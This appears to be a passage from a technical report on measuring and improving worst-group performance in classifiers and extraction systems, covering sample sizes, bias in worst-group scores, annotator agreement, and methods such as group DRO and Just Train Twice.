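| To show that recall exceeds | Items needed with no misses | Items needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

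If serious reactions make up 1% of items, a random sample needs about 5,900 items to include 59 of them and 29,900 to include 299. Of the eight contract clause types with recall reported earlier, only Governing Law occurs in at least 59 test contracts.

These numbers also depend on the items being independent. All five Source Code Escrow passages in the test contracts came from the same contract, so missing all five is closer to one failure than to five. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped by passage and found that, with little data, even the standard correction for such clusters gave unreliable intervals. An evaluator with few documents should therefore report both the number of items and how many documents they came from.

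Clinical prediction also lacks data for many patient groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of model across 156 patient groups, only 57 of which were large enough for an adequately powered comparison. The largest difference it estimated for any group had substantial statistical uncertainty.

### How much data a gap needs

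Showing that a system serves one group worse than another takes more data than measuring either group alone, because both scores are uncertain. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, used Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to stray from the true mean, to calculate how much data is enough. To claim with confidence $\rho$ that an observed gap $\delta$ is real, the number of examples must satisfy

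$$n>\frac{\left(2\sigma^2+\dfrac{2C}{3\gamma}\,\delta\right)\ln\dfrac{2}{1-\rho}}{\delta^2}$$

Here $C$ is the largest cost of an error, $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the smaller group's share of the data, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one example's contribution to the estimated gap. Detecting a five-point gap in accuracy between two equally large groups at 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples, 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, which was at the time the largest dataset for measuring gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. With WinoBias, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to be detected at the same confidence.

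That figure is very conservative because it assumes the largest possible variance, which for an accuracy score would require the system to get almost everything wrong. With an error rate of about 10% in both groups, the same formula gives roughly 1,300 examples. In Ethayarajh's check on a dataset with known gaps, intervals from only 100 examples contained the true gap every time, more often than the required 95%.

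But the formula gives a much larger sample size when one group is rare. If the smaller group makes up 1% of a random sample instead of half, and the error rate is still 10%, the requirement rises to about 35,000 examples, only 350 of them from the rare group. Most of the annotation budget would go to examples that barely reduce the uncertainty.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a system has a true recall of exactly 90% in each of ten categories, and the test contains 50 items from each. By chance, some categories will score above 90% and some below, and the worst-group score is the lowest of the ten. The lowest-scoring category has 8.45 misses on average instead of five, so the expected worst-group recall is 83.1%. In about 73% of such tests, at least one category would score below an 85% floor, although the system's true recall is above the floor in all ten. With 500 items per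 category, the expected worst-group recall rises to about 88%.

This bias can only go in one direction. Let $g^*$ be the category with the lowest true recall. The lowest observed score can never be higher than the observed score of $g^*$, which is right on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat a_g\right]\le \mathbb{E}\left[\hat a_{g^*}\right]=\min_g a_g$$

The bias is largest when several groups have similar true scores, because any of them could come out lowest. It almost disappears when one group scores far below the rest.

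Uneven group sizes also make the worst-group score less reliable, because the smallest groups have the noisiest scores. Suppose nine categories have 500 test items each and a true recall of 90%, while a tenth has only ten items and a true recall of 92%. In about 19% of tests, the system would find eight or fewer of those ten items, and the evaluator would report the system's best category as its worst.

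The measured gap between the best and worst groups is biased upwards. In the example with ten equally good categories of 50 items, the highest observed recall averages 96.0%, so the expected gap is almost 13 points even though the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summaries of group differences that they examined. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into five to 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a system treats languages less equally than age bands merely because the test covers more languages than age bands.

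Lum and colleagues propose a correction that uses the variance of the group scores instead of the gap. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance between groups plus the mean sampling variance of their scores, so the evaluator can estimate the mean sampling variance and subtract it. In the example above, each category has a sampling variance of 0.9 × 0.1/50, which accounts for all the expected spread.

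Bootstrapping needs a second correction because resampling adds its own noise. When the simulated groups performed equally well, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. With both corrections, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. On census records, the uncorrected method showed clear differences in recall by race and age, while the corrected intervals included zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the system treated the groups equally, and a variance also doesn't show which group needs help.

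An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem either if the group was chosen because its result stood out. In simulations based on clinical trials, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found that unadjusted 95% bounds for a subgroup selected using the data held only 87% to 92% of the time.

### What chance does to a reported gain

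Developers usually try many models, settings or instructions and report the best, so the best system's score includes some luck. Marchenko and Somov, whose results on toxic comments showed how metrics can conflict, designed their experiments to measure how this luck affects worst-group scores.

The researchers began with a hand-written instruction for each task, then used up to six automatic search methods to try to improve it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote new versions, Gemma 3 12B carried them out, and each search kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The researchers also wrote eleven versions that changed only the rule for unsure cases, for example by requiring an 80% probability before calling a comment toxic. These versions show how much a developer can achieve just by making the model stricter or more lenient. Every test set had equal numbers of examples for each combination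 of group and label, except that the researchers dropped a few examples with unreadable answers.

To separate real gains from luck, they used a paired bootstrap. They drew 4,000 resampled test sets, used the same sets for every instruction, and recalculated each instruction's gain over the original. They then subtracted each instruction's observed gain from its resampled gains to simulate the case where no instruction is better than the original. The largest remaining gain in each resample is what the best instruction would appear to gain by luck alone, and the chance baseline is the mean of these largest gains.

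| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| Instructions compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst-group balanced accuracy, original instruction | 66.5% | 83.8% | 72.1% |
| **Best gain in the minimum (points)** | **1.9** | **3.8** | **3.4** |
| **Chance baseline (points)** | **2.7** | **1.4** | **1.9** |
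| 95th percentile of chance gains (points) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Probability of such a gain by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Resamples in which the worst group stays the worst (median) | 47% | 91% | 93% |
| Downward bias of the minimum (points, median) | 1.31 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 instructions gained less than the average gain expected by chance. Only the gain on MultiNLI exceeded the 95th percentile of chance gains. On all three datasets, the gain expected by chance was about three times as large for the worst-group score as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set, because each group contains only part of the data.

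CivilComments also shows why worst-group scores are less reliable when groups are similar. For the typical instruction, the worst group changed in more than half of the resamples. When the researchers split the test set in half, only 60% of the differences in worst-group score detected on one half were also detected on the other, compared with 89% for mean balanced accuracy. None of the remaining differences was detected in the opposite direction, so using the worst-group score mostly meant missing differences rather than reversing them.

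The minimum can also understate a real gain. In the earlier comparison of languages, Rewrite 1 raised balanced accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 10.1), but the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant, because German became the worst language. A change in strictness alone would not explain the Amharic gain, since Rewrite 1 caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments while the best of the eleven simple edits caught 76% at almost the same rate of false alarms.

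The number of groups affects how many gains are significant, even when the groups are random. Marchenko and Somov took the MultiNLI predictions and randomly assigned the examples to groups of equal size. With a single group, 17 of the 22 instructions from the search methods showed a significant gain. With ten groups, typically none did. The predictions were the same, but each group had only a tenth of the examples, and the intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups. A developer who adds groups to a fixed test set can therefore expect fewer significant results, even if the system is improving as much as before.

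Four instructions had a significant gain on the initially worst group. The researchers ran them unchanged on two other models that were about as accurate with the original instruction and largely struggled with the same groups. The table shows changes in balanced accuracy, in points:

| Initially worst group | Instruction | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Rewrite 1 | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
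| Amharic | Rewrite 2 | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| "Verbatim" genre | From the APE search | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| "Verbatim" genre | From the GEPA search | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the new model, and three of the four "verbatim" results became significant losses. Luck in selecting the winning instructions could explain gains that shrink towards zero, but not significant losses. The researchers conclude that the searches had fitted the instructions to Gemma's particular errors. A developer who switches models should therefore measure the worst-group score again, even if the instruction stays the same.

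### Seven checks and their limits

Marchenko and Somov use these results to derive seven checks for a reported worst-group gain. The first six need only the predictions the developer already has.

1. Compare the systems on the whole test, without groups, to see whether the change improved anything or only shifted the balance between misses and false alarms.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups and see whether the result differs from the one with real groups.
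3. Report the number of candidates, the chance baseline and the 95th percentile of chance gains beside the best gain.
4. Report how often the worst group remains the worst under resampling.
5. Report the number of groups and the width of the intervals, and try another number of groups.
6. Report the gain on the initially worst group beside the gain in the minimum.
7. Test the change on a second model. In their study, this cost less than $2.50 per dataset.

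The third check has to use the actual candidates. A baseline calculated from the eleven simple edits was too low on all three datasets, because the automatic searches changed more of the model's answers, which made their gains noisier.

A developer should also report the rule for choosing the final instruction. In simulations of different rules on MultiNLI, the selected instruction had a significant worst-group gain in 75% of cases on average. Adding a penalty for long instructions reduced that share to zero.

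All of this evidence comes from yes-or-no classification with balanced test sets, not extraction. The claim about transfer rests on four gains and two other models. All three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and the multilingual test included only nine instructions from the search methods. The researchers registered 18 predictions before running their follow-up studies; five held, four held in part and nine failed. They give this as one reason to run the checks on a system's actual predictions.

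The problems are probably worse in extraction, where some categories have hundreds of test items and others fewer than ten. Because one document can contain several records, the evaluator should bootstrap by resampling whole documents. Even then, the bootstrap cannot show how uncertain the score is for a category with only a handful of items. If a system found all five items in a category, every resample will also show 100%.

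### Building a test set for rare categories

The most direct remedy is to put more rare items in the test set. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did this for chest X-rays when demonstrating their software for comparing performance across patient groups. They sampled 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all cases where fewer were available. The resulting test set had 1,757 images.

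In extraction, someone first has to find the rare items. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 messages, and a keyword search flags 2,000 that might report a serious reaction. Annotators read 500 of the flagged messages (one in four) and 980 of the others (one in 100). They find the following:

| | Share read | Serious reactions found by annotators | Of these, found by the system | Estimated total | Estimated total found by the system |
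|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 1 in 4 | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| Other messages | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The unweighted recall is 90 out of 102, or 88%. But each reaction in the second row represents 100 in the full collection, while each one in the first row represents only four, so the weighted estimate is 360 out of 600, or 60%. The unweighted recall is far too high because reactions that are easy to find by keyword are also easy for the system.

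*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows that such errors occur in practice. It compared an automatic image judge with human annotators on a sample chosen partly by score. The annotators' average ratings ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. Without reweighting, the estimated bias was off by more than 0.38 in one experimental condition.

Reweighting can let a few heavily weighted items decide the result. If annotators had found one reaction among the unflagged messages instead of two, the estimate would have been 72%; with three, it would have been 51%. Adding a second search method or reading more unflagged messages would make the estimate steadier. The system under test should not be the only means of finding candidates, since its misses would then never enter the test set.

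Precision needs reweighting too, because it depends on how common each class is in the test set. A system that finds 80% of serious reactions and mislabels 1% of symptoms as serious reactions has a precision of 47% when there are 90 symptoms for every reaction, but 99% when there are equal numbers of each.

A report with many categories also needs intervals that hold for all of them together. If ten categories have independent 95% intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one misses its true value. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the ten categories, giving each a 99.5% interval. For System B's 8 out of 10, this widens the Wilson interval from 49–94% to 37–96%.

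A developer who wants to show that every category has a recall above 95% can test each one at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one category has a recall of 95% or lower, and that category would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. The chance that all ten pass is no higher. The developer therefore needs 59 items without a miss in each category, however many categories there are. The correction becomes necessary when the developer singles out particular categories as good or bad.

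The software from Sutariya and Petersen automates much of this work from a table of predictions, correct answers and group labels. It calculates Wilson intervals for scores such as recall, then compares each group with a complementary group instead of testing every possible pair. For each comparison, it repeatedly shuffles the data to see how large a difference chance would produce. It then applies Holm's correction, which at the 5% level compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. Users can also set a minimum group size, but this is risky for safety-critical categories because it can remove the rare ones from the report. Showing "8 of 10, 49–94%" is better than leaving the row out.

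Another way to steady a small category's score is to borrow information from related ones. In a version that Marchenko and Somov tested, the evaluator adds $\kappa$ imaginary items that score the average over groups:

$$\tilde a_g=\frac{n_g\hat a_g+\kappa\,\bar a}{n_g+\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=10$, System A's recall on serious reactions rises from 40% to 58%, because the adjustment pulls it toward the system's 75% average over the three categories. The adjustment is reasonable if serious reactions are about as hard as the other categories, but dangerous if they are harder, because it hides the failure the test was meant to find. An evaluator should adjust a score using only categories with similar wording and causes of error, and should also publish the raw counts.

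Merging categories has a similar trade-off. On MultiNLI, two instructions had significant gains with ten genres, and twelve did with two broad groups. On CivilComments, merging eight identities into two groups roughly halved the average size of the differences and revealed no gains.

A report that averages several training runs must also state whether it took the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose recall on dose changes is 70% in one run and 90% in the next, while recall on serious reactions is 90% and then 70%. Taking the minimum in each run and then averaging gives 70%, but averaging each category first and then taking the minimum gives 80%. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) specify in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that they find the worst group within each run before averaging. Taking the minimum first better reflects what a hospital would get from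 installing one of the systems, although it also includes more of the downward bias. Averaging first can hide that every system neglects some category.

### When annotators disagree

More items won't help if the labels are wrong. Evaluators usually measure label quality by having two people annotate the same text, and many researchers treat the agreement between the two annotators as the highest score a system can reach. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was an approximate version of this claim.

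A model's score can exceed the agreement between annotators, so that agreement is not a strict upper limit. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of the claim that it is and found no study that established it. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement, including systems for recognising entities in clinical notes. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reproduced the effect in a simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items with some randomness and reached an F1 of 0.58 against each other. A model trained on their labels reached 0.67 against them because it learned which label was more likely and chose it consistently. Models can still score below the annotators' agreement if they lack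 information that the annotators use.

If two annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A perfect system would match either annotator 90% of the time, so its highest measurable score is the annotators' accuracy, which here is above their agreement rate but below 100%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that evaluators can observe the agreement but not the accuracy. They can infer accuracy from agreement only by making assumptions, and annotators who share a mistaken reading of the guidelines will agree while both are wrong.

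When a category is rare, annotation errors can give even a perfect system a low score. Suppose that ten of 1,000 items are truly serious reactions, and an annotator recognises nine of them but also mistakenly marks 1% of the other 990, which is about ten more. The reference then contains about 19 "serious reactions", of which only nine are real, so a perfect system would have a measured recall of about 48%. Two such annotators would agree on 98% of all items, but their F1 on serious reactions would be only about 43%.

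Overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement on a dataset's rare categories. *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature* describes extracted statements labelled by how certain they are. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.91, but only six of the 2,179 statements in the test set are "doubtful", so they could have disagreed on all six with little effect on that score. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the general point that the same agreement score can conceal disagreement on the most critical items.

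Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.75 on the same statements. Kappa also depends on how common a label is. In the simulations in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), one chance-corrected measure fell when labels were very rare or very common, another rose, and a third stayed constant. A rule such as "above 0.8 is good" can therefore be misleading for a rare category. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals for agreement and analysing where annotators disagree.

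In extraction, annotators can also disagree about where an item begins and ends. *DiMB-RE*, a collection of research papers on diet and gut bacteria, reports agreement both with exact boundaries and with partial overlap allowed, so readers can see how much of the disagreement concerns boundaries. It also uses the sections with lower agreement only for training, which keeps unreliable labels out of the test set. But a developer who did this for a safety-critical category might also remove the hardest cases from the test set.

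The annotation budget is better spent on having an expert review every item that any annotator or system marked as a serious reaction. In the example with 1,000 items, the first annotator marked only about 19, and reviewing those would remove most of the ten mistakes. The expert should also read a random sample of the unmarked items, because reviewing the marked ones cannot reveal a reaction that everyone missed.

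## Why does protecting the worst group often lower the average, and when does it not?

Protecting the worst group lowers average accuracy when a system already does about as well as its data and design allow, because a gain for one group then has to come from another. Many systems have not reached that limit. On a set of bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points with no loss on average. Raising it by about 14 more points lowered average accuracy by about four. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifying images or whole texts, so it helps explain how the trade-off works but is weak evidence of how large the trade-off would be in extraction.

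### The Pareto frontier

A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other available system does better on one group without doing worse on another. Of the three systems compared earlier, A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B does better than C on at least one group and no worse on any. A developer has to trade one group's performance for another's only if their current system is already on the frontier.

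More data, a larger model or a different way of setting cut-offs can move the frontier between worst-group and average accuracy outwards, so a developer may later be able to avoid a trade-off that is unavoidable today.

Average accuracy is a weighted sum of the groups' accuracies. If a system already has the highest achievable average, no change that helps its worst group can also raise that average. Ordinary training is meant to produce such a system. So when a method raises both worst-group and average accuracy, either ordinary training fell short of the highest achievable average, or the test data contain a different mix of groups from the training data. Both happen in the results below.

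### Where the cost comes from

The simplest cause is a single cut-off for groups whose scores differ. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a message reports a serious reaction, and its estimates run lower for Spanish messages:

| Estimated probability | English, reaction (100) | English, no reaction (900) | Spanish, reaction (10) | Spanish, no reaction (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 90 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
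| 30% to 50% | 6 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Below 30% | 4 | 780 | 1 | 86 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the system finds five of the ten Spanish reactions and classifies 96.7% of all messages correctly. Lowering the cut-off to 30% for both languages finds nine Spanish reactions but adds 100 false alarms in English, which reduces accuracy to 88.3%. Lowering it only for Spanish finds the same nine and gives 96.8% accuracy, so the eight-point loss came entirely from using the same cut-off for both languages. Separate cut-offs work only if the system can identify the group when it makes the prediction. This is easy when the group is a language or a clinic, but impossible when it is the true category, because that is what the system has to predict.

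Protecting the worst group sometimes lowers the average because the model gives up a useful cue. If a keyword points to the right label for 95% of items and the wrong one for the other 5%, a model that follows it scores 95% on average but 0% on the items where it misleads. If the rest of the text gives the right label 90% of the time in both groups, a model that ignores the keyword scores 90% on both measures. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help the average if they err independently, because the keyword is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. Ignoring the keyword therefore lowers the average by five points as long as the data stay the same. If the keyword's reliability in use drops below 90%, ignoring it gives the higher average too.

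Weighting rare examples more heavily also makes the training data go less far. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. If 10 of 1,000 examples each get a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(990+10\times 50)^2}{990+10\times 50^2}\approx 85$$

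The ten examples now carry a third of the total weight, so the model is likely to learn their quirks along with what they have in common. A weight of 5 would leave an effective sample of about 870, so modest weights reduce the effective sample only slightly. Collecting more rare examples is better, since they then need less weight. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to what happens inside a neural network.

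Extra weight also magnifies labelling mistakes. If annotators mislabelled three of those ten examples, the three mistakes count as much as 150 ordinary examples. There is some evidence of this from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* notes that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO's average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Some of that rise may come from more accurate test labels, since the comparison does not separate their effect from that of better training labels.

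If a model fits every training example, these weights have little effect, because fifty times a loss near zero is still near zero. Under stronger regularisation, the weights begin to affect which examples the model gets wrong.

### How group DRO sets the weights

The largest group loss is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next, so group DRO rewrites it using weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and add up to 1:

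$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight goes there. Training becomes a minimax problem. The weights move to make the weighted loss as large as possible, while the model's parameters move to make it small. Sagawa and colleagues alternate between small steps of each kind:

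$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}\qquad\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Take three groups with equal weights, losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, and $\eta=1$:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| Dose changes | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
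| Serious reactions | 1.2 | 0.33 | 3.32 | 0.57 |

Serious reactions now have more than half of the weight, no matter how few of them are in the data. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would raise their weight to 0.78.

This worked example updates all the group weights at once. At each step, the published algorithm draws one group at random, takes an example from it, and changes only that group's weight before rescaling. Its training time is within 5% of ordinary training time. The proof that it converges covers only convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. STaR-DRO, which Fodeh and colleagues propose for patient messages, belongs to the same family of methods.

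Because each update multiplies the previous weight, a group can keep a large weight after it has stopped being the worst. If the loss on serious reactions fell to 0.2 after the first update and the other losses didn't change, serious reactions would still have a weight of 0.57 after the next update, even though dose changes would now have the highest loss.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, ran into this problem when training a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. They treated each subject as a group. A brief burst in the measured loss on code raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until training ended, even though code was no longer the worst subject. The worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. On 54% of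 the steps outside such bursts, the gap between the two worst subjects was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. An extraction category with two or three examples per batch would probably have losses at least as noisy.

### Group DRO and fixed weights

If group DRO just ends up at some set of group weights, a developer might hope to choose those weights in advance and train in the ordinary way. *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (Słowik, Bottou and colleagues, 2022) examines how far this is possible. Suppose there are finitely many groups and every group's expected loss is differentiable at a local minimum of the group DRO problem. Then, for some mixture of the groups, the gradient of the average loss is zero at that point. With infinitely many groups, the result needs further conditions, mainly that the groups' distributions do not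 spread out without limit and that the gradients change smoothly with the parameters.

If no mixture had a zero gradient, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss at once, so the model could not have been at a minimum of the largest loss. It could not have been on the frontier either, because the same change would improve it for every group.

A zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum, though. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a loss curve that has several local minima. Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while ordinary training reaches 1.0 however the two points are weighted. For continuous convex losses, with convex and bounded sets of parameters and distributions, they prove that some weighting always makes the group DRO solution a minimum. Even then, finding the weights means solving the group DRO problem first, so common recipes,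 such as weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency, are guesses.

Słowik and colleagues also prove a converse, for a version of the problem that subtracts a reference value $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\,\bigl(L_g(\theta)-r_g\bigr)$$

Any local minimum of the average loss, on any mixture of the groups, is also a local minimum of this worst-group problem if each reference value $r_g$ is set to the group's loss at that minimum. Ordinary training therefore also solves a worst-group problem, but its reference values are the group losses it ends with, not values someone chose.

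They recommend setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. In the earlier example of badly scanned documents and Spanish messages, plain group DRO would keep shifting weight to the scans, whose loss is higher but can hardly fall. With the reference values, it would shift weight to the Spanish messages instead. The schedule that Chen and colleagues propose similarly compares each subject with its own best level so far, and it also limits the effect of sudden bursts.

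### The experiments that set the pattern

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training and group DRO on three datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387. MultiNLI is the collection of sentence pairs in which negation words mislead the model. They used ResNet50, a standard image model, for the photographs and BERT, an early language model, for the sentences.

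They varied the regularisation in two ways. A strong penalty on large parameter values keeps the model simple, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted all the training data.

| Dataset and regularisation | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
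| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, where models trained with and without it had fitted nearly every training example. The paper describes all three datasets this way, but its figures show a gain of 16.9 points on Waterbirds. The claim that reweighting does nothing without regularisation is therefore a bit too strong.

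With ordinary training on Waterbirds, regularisation cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% or 6.7%, depending on the setting, because a model that can't fit every example fails first on the 56 atypical photographs. Comparing ordinary training with group DRO under the same regularisation can therefore overstate the benefit of group DRO, since nobody would deploy an ordinary model with 6.7% worst-group accuracy.

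A fairer comparison gives each method its own best settings. Sagawa and colleagues did this with a wider search, and added simple balancing, which draws training examples from every group equally often. Each cell shows average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Simple balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
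| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Simple balancing achieved most of the worst-group gain on the photograph datasets. On MultiNLI, it lowered both average and worst-group accuracy, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight.

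On Waterbirds, each further gain in worst-group accuracy lowered the average by more. Group DRO with standard regularisation reached 76.9% on the worst group without lowering average accuracy. The strong penalty raised this to 84.6% but lowered the average by 0.8 points. The researchers then added an adjustment of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 but only 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. Adding more for small groups makes sense because their accuracy fell more between training and test, by 15.4 points on the smallest group compared with 1.0 on the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points and lowered the average by 2.9. With $C=4$ the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of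 the large ones.

Gaining the last few points of worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy far more than gaining the earlier ones. On CelebA, the same adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1.

### Training twice

Group DRO and simple balancing need a group label on every training example, which is expensive if annotators have to read each comment and note whom it mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, need group labels only on a smaller validation set. Their method works as follows:

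1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, so that it doesn't fit everything.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with those examples repeated several times.

The validation set decides how long the first model trains and how often the examples repeat. The table again shows average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
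|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. Group DRO did better on both measures on the first three, so some of that loss comes from training without group labels. Most of the examples that Just Train Twice repeated were outside the group where ordinary training did worst. Only 19.1% of them on Waterbirds and 2.2% on MultiNLI belonged to that group. Which examples were repeated within each group mattered little, however. When the researchers swapped each repeated photograph on Waterbirds for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell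 by only 0.7 points.

Liu and colleagues report that on CivilComments, just balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as group DRO on the worst group. This suggests that much of the problem is label imbalance, which a developer can fix without knowing whom the comments mention.

How the developer picks the settings matters about as much as the method. When the researchers tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 photographs, worked well, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

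### Where the average fell, held or rose in later work

Results from 2025 cover the whole range. In the table, Evidential Alignment is Ye and colleagues' method. It needs no group labels and gives extra weight to a first model's mistakes according to how uncertain that model was. Last-layer retraining takes an ordinary model and retrains only its final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

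| Data | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Evidential Alignment | 90.8% → 79.9% | 22.0% → 73.6% |
| CivilComments | Evidential Alignment | 92.6% → 87.1% | 57.4% → 80.2% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 97.3% → 92.7% | 62.6% → 90.6% |
| MultiNLI | Evidential Alignment | 82.4% → 80.6% | 67.9% → 74.5% |
| Waterbirds | Last-layer retraining | 97.3% → 97.0% | 62.6% → 90.2% |
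| Coloured digits | Group DRO | 12.9% → 74.8% | 3.4% → 73.1% |

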